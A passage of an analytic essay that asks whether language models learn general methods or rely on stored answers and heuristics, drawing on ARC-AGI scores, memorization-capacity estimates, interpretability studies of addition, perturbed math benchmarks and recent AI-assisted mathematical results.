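|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, public | 82.8% | about $17 |
| o3 with 172 times the computing, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, public | 91.5% | perhaps $2,900 |
| Vakde's small network | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44% | about $0.002, training included |
| Competition winner, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
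| Competition winner, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | within the contest's hardware limit |

The rise from 24% to 91.25% is good evidence that solvers now do more with limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, without internet access. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another revises their answers. But they all run on a language model with 176 billion parameters, which had learned a great deal before the test. The contest limits the computing used during the test, but not the computing or data used to build the model.

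Small networks trained from scratch are better evidence about learning. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. His 67 cents covers all the training, which o3's $6,677 does not include. The network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by late 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. At low cost, Case and Danger combined AlexNot, their program without neural networks, with the 2025 winner and scored 31.53%, more than either system had scored alone.

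*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this as support for Chollet's approach. The gaps are a good reason to publish costs, but cost per puzzle differs from the efficiency Chollet defined. It includes computing, which his formula leaves out, and usually excludes the knowledge a system brings to the test, which his formula counts.

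### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a better test would let the solver try things out and score it by how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, comes close to this. Its turn-based games are played on a 64-by-64 grid, with no stated rules or goal. For each level, the testers compare the number of actions a system takes with a baseline from people playing for the first time, and a score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026).

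The best verified score on the hidden games was 0.51% at launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both stayed below 1%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that passes observations and moves between a model and a game. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved the model's reasoning between requests. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

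| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) gives the surrounding software too much credit. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game, and human players also remember their own thinking between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 from keeping its reasoning and condensing long histories. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions.

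Other harnesses do supply part of the skill. The one by Zeng and colleagues has a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, partly because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. In Chollet's terms, the method is prior knowledge that its designers built in. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without that harness, writing down the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said the key question was how robust the ability is.

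Testing GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $18,817 for the 99.9% run. More reasoning lowered the cost. At the medium setting with the standard harness, the model scored 38.6%, and the test cost $48,090 because it needed more moves and so more calls to the model. For o3, by contrast, a higher score had cost far more. Offline systems also did well, and Tufa Labs won the competition for this version with 72.56%. Frieder's system, which kept files of confirmed and rejected rules instead of training any parameters on the test games, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

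These scores show that some systems now need as few moves as people to learn an unfamiliar game. Counting moves comes much closer to measuring efficiency in Chollet's sense than counting solved puzzles does, but it leaves out the computation between moves and everything the model learned before its first move. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Practice, priors and slow learners

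An unpublished puzzle can still be familiar to a model. ARC's grids consist of symbols, and its displays assign a colour to each. According to *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, some models used the right colours although nobody had mentioned them. They had presumably met ARC material in training, which suggests practice with this kind of puzzle, though not that they had memorized the hidden answers. ARC-AGI-3's format was unfamiliar in March, but by September a developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games. Keeping the test games hidden rules out stored solutions, but only someone who knows the training data can say how new the games were to the model, and developers rarely publish that data.

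Chollet deals with unequal starting points by comparing only systems with similar priors, since he concedes that measuring priors fully would be impractical. It is hard to see how this could work for a person and a language model. The people who solved ARC's puzzles had decades of experience with objects and pictures, on top of whatever evolution gave them, and Chollet acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what that was. A language model starts the test having been trained on an enormous amount of text. His formula would count only the background relevant to the puzzle, but nobody knows how much of it is relevant for either the person or the model. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than most testers, but this doesn't show that it used less information.

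The puzzles might also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet himself said that nobody had shown that success on ARC predicts success elsewhere, and that his hopes for it might "prove fully incorrect". A high score on hidden puzzles is strong evidence about other puzzles from the same designers, but researchers would have to test performance on anything else, as with Levesque's longer lists.

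Even a perfect measure of learning efficiency would not measure understanding. Someone who took ten years to learn Chinese may understand it as well as someone who took two, and a gifted linguist who hasn't started learning it doesn't understand it at all. Chollet is defining intelligence, not understanding, and he offers his definition as only one useful one among many. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence as a whole reduces to this kind of efficiency but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

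Quick learning is useful evidence against memorization, because a system that has seen only three examples has few answers to store, but slow learning isn't evidence of memorization. Chollet's formula lowers a learner's score for each additional piece of relevant experience, whereas the theorem of Blumer and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee with more examples. If two learners arrive at the same 1,000-bit rule, one after 10,000 random examples and the other after 100,000, the theorem limits the rule's error to 7% given the first learner's examples and to 0.7% given the second's.

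## How much of a language model could be a lookup table

Language models are trained on trillions of tokens of text, so many of their correct answers could be copied from that text. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest starting from the null hypothesis that a language model is a real version of Block's machine, then looking for evidence against it. They compare such a model to a student who finds a test's answer key online. They conclude that language models can copy long passages but can also blend patterns from their training text into something new.

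The strong form of the lookup-table hypothesis is that a model stores a reply to everything anyone could type. The weak form is that it stores replies to most of what people actually ask. Measurements of storage refute the strong form but not the weak one.

### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small networks on random text, which contains no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers measured how much a network had stored by calculating how many bits its predictions saved in encoding the sequences. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences, and training on more sequences didn't raise the total. Across the networks, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

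Morris and colleagues call this a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store information. The figure also varies with the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for networks that had to memorize random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits. In each case, storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

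A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest network in the random-text experiment had 20 million parameters. But the exact figure hardly matters for a complete table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible prompts of 50 tokens. Even if every parameter stored the full 16 bits it usually occupies and every reply were a single yes or no, the model couldn't cover all the prompts of three tokens.

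| What the model would store | Bits needed | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| All sums of two numbers below 100 | 76,000 | 21,000 |
| All sums of two numbers below 1,000 | 11 million | 3 million |
| A billion passages of 100 words | 5 × 10^11 | 140 billion |
| Yes or no for every plausible English prompt of 50 tokens | about 10^60 | about 3 × 10^59 |
| Yes or no for every possible prompt of 50 tokens | 10^250 | about 3 × 10^249 |

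The third row assumes that a passage takes 500 bits, roughly what the best compression programs achieve on Wikipedia. A billion such passages would use about a seventh of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. The model therefore has plenty of room for stock replies to familiar questions, and a machine would need nothing more if judges kept to familiar remarks. But facts take up more space than one might expect. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorizing everything in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters.

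Language models usually train on far more text than they can store. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold only one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't have stored most of that text word for word. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorized individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, they retained less about each passage and got better at predicting passages they hadn't seen. The researchers mention one theory, which they didn't test directly, that a full network has to share information between passages.

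They also tested whether networks could continue a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. With the largest training sets, the networks succeeded about as often on passages they had never seen as on passages from their training data. Reproducing a text therefore doesn't prove that a model stored it, just as a correct answer to "What is 2^100?" may come from calculation rather than memory. But the researchers had removed duplicates from the data, while ordinary training text repeats popular passages many times. Millière and Buckner point to lawsuits documenting that models like GPT-4 have reproduced substantial portions of copyrighted text.

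### A working lookup table for text

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts text purely by lookup. The system finds the longest ending of the prompt that also occurs in its collection of documents, then counts which tokens came next there. If the last twenty tokens never occur in sequence, it tries the last nineteen, and so on.

Infini-gram's full collection contains 5 trillion tokens. An explicit table of phrase counts would waste space. For a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table covering only five-token phrases would take up 28 terabytes. Infini-gram instead stores the text and a sorted list of every position in it, which lets it find phrases of any length. This takes 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for the smaller collection and 35 terabytes for the full one.

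Liu and colleagues measured infini-gram's accuracy with a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test material. It predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a system that looked only at the previous four tokens. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. It was often good at completing common phrases, long words such as "hippopotamus" and names that had already been started, but not at recalling facts, such as which person's name should come next.

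Nearly half of ordinary text is therefore predictable by lookup alone, so predicting the next word correctly is weak evidence of anything more than lookup. But the smaller index takes up about 2.5 terabytes, 18 times as much as Llama 2 70B, one of the neural networks in the comparison. Infini-gram and Llama 2 also succeed on partly different tokens. Infini-gram was still right more than 20% of the time on tokens where Llama 2 did very badly, and combining the two gave better predictions than Llama 2 alone. This would be surprising if Llama 2 were merely a compressed copy of such an index.

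### From stored sums to a method

Researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to find out how it produces its answers. This is easiest with a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one to add numbers modulo 113. Totals start again from zero at 113, as the hours do at 12, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it got nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

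The network had changed its method. Instead of relying on stored answers, it now worked roughly as follows.

1. Treat each number as a rotation around a circle with 113 equal steps, so that 55 is 55/113 of a full turn.
2. Combine the two rotations with the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine. Going past a full turn starts the count again, so the network needs no separate step for the remainder.
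3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the combined rotation. The correct answer gets the highest score, 1.

On a single circle, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 13. The network separates them more clearly by using five circles, on which one step covers 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing frequencies from the calculation. Without the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, the network did no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

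They also found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built the circular method while keeping its stored answers, and finally lost those answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the last phase. The network answered the training pairs correctly almost throughout, so a tester who used only those pairs would not have noticed the change.

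A table of all 12,769 sums needs about 87,000 bits, and the network's roughly 230,000 parameters could hold that even at 0.8 bits each, so lack of space didn't force the change. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that developers often add during training. Between two mechanisms that give equally confident answers, training then favours the one with smaller parameters. Memorizing requires storing more for each new example, whereas a general method already covers it. Above some critical number of examples, the general method therefore needs smaller parameters than memorizing does.

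Below that number, memorizing is more efficient, so Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the method would go back to memorizing if it continued training on a small enough set of examples. When they tried this, the network's accuracy on new pairs collapsed. Another network, trained on close to the critical number of examples, settled at 83% accuracy on new pairs.

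These experiments support part of the view held by Searle's critics, since a resource limit can turn a table into a method. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without a penalty on the size of the parameters. But such a penalty is different from a limit on running time or program length, and it can also favour the table. The circular method also appears in a network with a simpler design, where *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes it to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of the network with favourable starting values come to dominate during training.

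### How language models add

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else. All the sums of two numbers below 1,000 would fit in about 3 million parameters, or 0.04% of Llama 3 8B, so the model's size is no evidence that it calculates them. Researchers have had to examine the internal workings of language models to find out whether they calculate sums, and have reached different conclusions.

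In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They replaced parts of a model's internal state with the state from a different problem to see whether the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers did most of the computation for each arithmetic operation. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron promotes answers between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Each makes the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely.

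Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose patterns fitted the problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a store of answers. In Pythia, these heuristics developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

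Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a method much closer to the circular one in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. The models represent numbers on a helix, which combines position along a line with position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-J copies the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt, its middle layers build the helix for the total, and its later layers turn that helix into an answer. When the researchers replaced GPT-J's internal state for a number with a helix they had calculated, the model could still add.

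They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they suggest that the method may be one of several working together. That would help reconcile the two studies. For example, a neuron that responds to even totals could get its input from the circle that repeats every 2, so the same neuron could be described as a heuristic in one study and as part of an algorithm in the other. Nikankin and colleagues similarly consider earlier work on circular representations correct but incomplete.

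Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that Anthropic's researchers found several paths working at once when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One path puts the total at around 92, while others give its ending as 95 and its last digit as 5. Together they produce the answer, 95. A review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes some of the components involved as "lookup table" features. One of them responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

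That component is a lookup, but so is each step in Levesque's pamphlet, and he counts its reader as adding because the reader has to combine the stored sums. By that standard, Claude could still be adding even though it uses small tables. Unlike some language models, the pamphlet always gives the right total. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98% of the time and GPT-J 80.5%.

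The models in both detailed studies received each number in the tests as a single token rather than as separate digits. A model that receives one digit at a time would have to add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark also warn that larger models may learn other algorithms, so the strongest models of 2026 may not add in the same way.

### One part that affects many replies

McDermott's construction suggests a test that doesn't depend on arithmetic, which is to change one part of a system and see how many replies change. One change to a program can alter many replies, whereas changing one entry in a lookup table of its replies alters only one. Researchers can make this kind of change inside a language model.

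In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found an internal pattern, called a feature, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum, the model brought the bridge into conversations on any subject and, if asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge. Anthropic has also found that Claude uses some of the same features in English, French and Chinese. Beckmann and Queloz regard such features as a basic form of understanding because they connect many descriptions of the same thing. They resemble the Aunt Bertha program's single record of her husband's name.

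Another example is the board game Othello, in which each move can flip several of the opponent's discs. Beckmann and Queloz describe a network that was trained only on lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Its training data left out all games that began with a particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, but it still made legal moves in those games. Li and colleagues could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

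The network could hardly have stored every game, and these changes affected its moves as one would expect if it were keeping track of the board. Later work found that the network uses many local rules, some of which apply only when certain neighbouring squares are occupied. It also seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game. Using local rules is compatible with keeping track of the board, since the rules can be how the network does it.

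An experiment by Merullo and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz also describe, provides the most direct evidence on how much of a language model works like a table. They separated the parts of a model that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group made the model much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions from a supplied passage. This suggests that memorization and more general abilities rely on partly separate mechanisms, though it doesn't show what percentage of the whole model works like a table.

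### Whether a collection of heuristics can understand

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a model connects different descriptions of one thing, as with the bridge. At the second, it connects things into facts and can track changes, as the Othello network does. At the third, it has a principle that unifies many facts. Their main example of this is the network that learned modular addition. They argue that language models can reach all three levels, but that each model is a "motley mix" that also includes stored text and shallow shortcuts.

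Researchers have found a circuit in language models that identifies valid arguments by their logical form. But other mechanisms respond to an argument's content and can override this circuit, so models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. Beckmann and Queloz see this as a reason to trust a model less than a person who relies on a few principles, even when both give the right answer.

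They accept that people use heuristics too. Someone adding 36 and 59 might see that the total is a bit under 100 and ends in 5, and we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't understand addition. The difference, in their view, is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a simpler principle behind them. This does distinguish people from a model that answers in one step, the kind the arithmetic studies examined. But people are also less reliable when they answer at a glance, and they often override a shortcut by writing out the steps. The fairer comparison is with a model trained to write out its reasoning first.

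A heuristic also covers more cases than an entry in a table. Nikankin and colleagues examined 3,200 important neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B. About half a million pairs of whole numbers add up to 1,000 or less, so even if each neuron had a different pattern, there would be more than 150 sums for every neuron. Each pattern has to apply to many sums, and each sum draws on several patterns. This method is much closer to Levesque's pamphlet than to his book of every possible list. If understanding comes in degrees, the model seems to have some understanding of addition, though less than someone who can also explain why the method works.

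Block criticises his machine for searching for ready-made replies, so his argument doesn't count against a model that combines thousands of partial rules. The same model may still retrieve a ready-made reply when it recites a famous speech, so it can resemble Block's machine on some questions but not others.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on unifying principles or on many shallow heuristics. That is true if the heuristics answer every test question correctly. But a heuristic that covers only some cases will fail on others, and a tester who suspects a particular heuristic can look for questions it gets wrong.

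## How models do on altered problems and on unsolved ones

The usual way to look for such questions is to alter a problem so that the same method still solves it. Stored answers, heuristics and a general method should then give different results.

| What the tester does | Stored answers | A set of heuristics | A general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes new problems of the same kind | Fails nearly all | Solves those with familiar features | Does as well as before |
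| Adds an irrelevant detail | Fails | Fails if the detail triggers a heuristic | Ignores the detail |
| Makes a puzzle longer | Fails beyond the longest stored solution | Fails more often | Continues, apart from slips |
| Asks for a concept's definition, then its use | Gives the definition only | Applies it to typical examples | Applies it to any example |
| Asks for the law behind correct predictions | Has none | Gives rules that hold only in places | Gives one law for all cases |

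People who know how to add still get some sums wrong, so a few errors don't show that a model lacks the method. Comparing its results with people's on the same questions helps, but testers have seldom done this.

### New word problems

GSM8K is a public set of over 8,000 school word problems that developers have long used to compare models. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched the two sets for number of steps and size of answer.

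They also tested both sets on people. Fourteen people who hadn't written any of the problems solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones. Others tried to pick the one new problem among four old ones and were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, and models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop further, which suggests that they had memorized part of it. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, a small model that dropped 6 points, solved over half of the new problems, while a table of GSM8K's answers would have solved almost none.

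A model can memorize many answers and still show only a small drop. Suppose a model can work out 95% of the problems and has stored every GSM8K answer. It would score 100% on GSM8K and 95% on the new set, a drop of 5 points. A weaker model that can work out 72% and has stored two sevenths of the answers would drop by 8 points. The comparison measures how much a score depends on memory, which is what matters for judging what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had seen some of the problems too, but had learned to solve them anyway. Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of memorization, and its developer probably didn't clean the training data for that model alone.

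### The same problem with different numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. The researchers take this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

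The spread is weak evidence for that. A solver with an 80% chance of getting each question right would have a standard deviation of 4 points on sets of 100 questions, and its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points. A better sign of memorization is that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones. If each model were equally likely to do better on either version, 21 or more would do better on the originals about once in 2,200 times. But all the models faced the same 100 originals, which may have had slightly easier numbers. The drop from the original questions to the altered ones was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

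*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar mix with somewhat newer models. Changing the numbers raised the rate of logical errors by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and by about 1 point for GPT-4o, and lowered it by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Arithmetic errors became more common with larger numbers. None of these figures is for a model from 2026.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. If the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25% discount on large bills reduces that to $18. Every model's accuracy fell by increasing amounts as clauses were added. A solver who made errors at a fixed rate per step would lose slightly less accuracy with each further step, so something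 else was making the longer problems harder. One possible reason, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a clause can add more than one step.

The most revealing change in GSM-Symbolic was to add a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, did significantly worse. Llama 3 8B did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to the same question without the extra clause.

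A heuristic such as "subtract the exceptions" explains why two models gave the same wrong answer, which a missing entry in a table wouldn't. Children might make this mistake too, because nearly all the numbers in school problems are needed for the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that the results of a student with real understanding wouldn't vary as the models' do when only names change, but they compare the models with each other, not with students.

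### Longer puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi is a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short method works for any number of disks. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the other N − 1 onto it. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves.

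*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported that models trained to reason before answering began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle when it had seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard for them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) interprets this as a sign that they implicitly recognised they couldn't finish.

Critics asked whether the models had run out of room to write. Apple's researchers answered that the models failed well before reaching their output limits. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, it came at around move 40.

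That answer shows the output limit didn't cut the models off, but it doesn't show that they lacked the method. A solver who knows the method but makes occasional slips would also fail abruptly as the puzzle grows, because a single wrong move spoils the solution.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 1 slip per 100 moves | At 1 slip per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
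| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 10^-16 % | 2% |

The correct moves at the start don't rule out stored solutions either. The ten-disk solution begins with the complete eight-disk solution, which begins with the 63-move six-disk solution. A model that had memorized the short solutions could therefore get a long way into a puzzle it couldn't solve. Starting the disks in an unusual arrangement would be a better test, because the general method is much easier to adapt than a memorized sequence.

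*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though the solution has 32,767 moves. The reply calls this "intact reasoning capabilities". The result shows that the models could produce a general method when asked for one, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they may have memorized it. The reply argues more convincingly that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, because it can consist of trivial decisions. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, while other puzzles have short solutions that are hard to find.

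Another of Apple's puzzles involved ferrying people across a river under restrictions, and according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, some of its starting positions had no solution. Failing to solve those shouldn't count against a model, although one with a general method should recognize that they are impossible. Few people would write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and most would want to work with the physical pegs and disks.

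### A correct definition and an accurate orbit

A model can also answer the usual questions about a concept correctly without being able to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts, then to classify examples, produce their own and edit others. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model that had given a correct definition failed to apply the concept. They named this the potemkin rate, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend, and found it high in every model and subject.

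Stored text explains well why a model can define a concept but fail to use it, because definitions appear in many textbooks in nearly the same words, while a request to edit a particular passage may be new. Heuristics also explain this gap, since they can cover typical examples and miss others. The gap is harder to reconcile with a general grasp of the concept, unless the tasks also required some other skill. Teachers can rely on a good definition as evidence of understanding because students who give one can usually use the concept. But students also memorize definitions, so judging how unusual the models are would require measuring the potemkin rate in people.

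*Potemkin Understanding* gives testers a practical reason to ask models to use concepts as well as define them. A test can also mislead, less obviously, when a model answers every ordinary question correctly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had found Newton's law, in which gravity depends on the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

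Their method gives a model a small amount of new information and examines how it extrapolates, on the principle that its guesses will reveal its assumptions. The researchers had the network predict forces, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions and found a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that a network the size of GPT-2 didn't represent gravitational force after training on 20 billion tokens, and that the cause was unclear.

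The network's accurate orbit predictions therefore weren't evidence that it had learned Newton's law, but they needn't have come from a table or a set of heuristics either. Decades before Newton explained the planets' orbits, Johannes Kepler described them as ellipses. Kepler's laws are a general method for predicting where a planet will be, though they don't apply to falling apples. He is a fair human comparison for the network, and few people would say that he understood nothing about planets. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on this kind of probe did better when trained for related new tasks, so failing to learn the law has practical consequences.

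These tests show that well-chosen questions can expose shallow processing without anyone examining a model's parameters. One irrelevant clause about kiwis was enough to do so. Vafa and colleagues needed more access, because they trained a model further to see how it extrapolates, which an ordinary user can't do. A failure is also evidence only about the model tested and the kind of question asked. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and models have since answered questions more novel than any altered benchmark could contain.

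### Answers that nobody had

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) explains that the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. The work has since led to further results.

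Two months later, on 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that if a transformation is given by polynomials and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another set of polynomials can undo the transformation. Anyone can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November.

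No model could have retrieved these answers from its training text, because nobody had written them. This is harder to establish for minor problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website devoted to Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier. A model could have "solved" such a problem by reproducing a proof from a forgotten paper, whereas a forgotten proof of the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to exist.

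In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the AI risk researcher Damon Binder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. He found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes his figures for the top 300. Of the 95 resolved in 2026, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88, and people without AI resolved seven.

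Binder also checked whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which would suggest that it tries many candidates until one works. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples, or 21%, among the 372 results that OpenAI released at once in October.

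### How much of it was search

A proof can also come from search, because a program such as Lean can check every step and reject whatever fails. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's attempts at a problem succeeds, and that each attempt costs a dollar. A correct proof then costs about $1,000, and someone who reads only that proof doesn't see the 999 failures. The system as a whole has done something new, even though most of what the model proposed was wrong.

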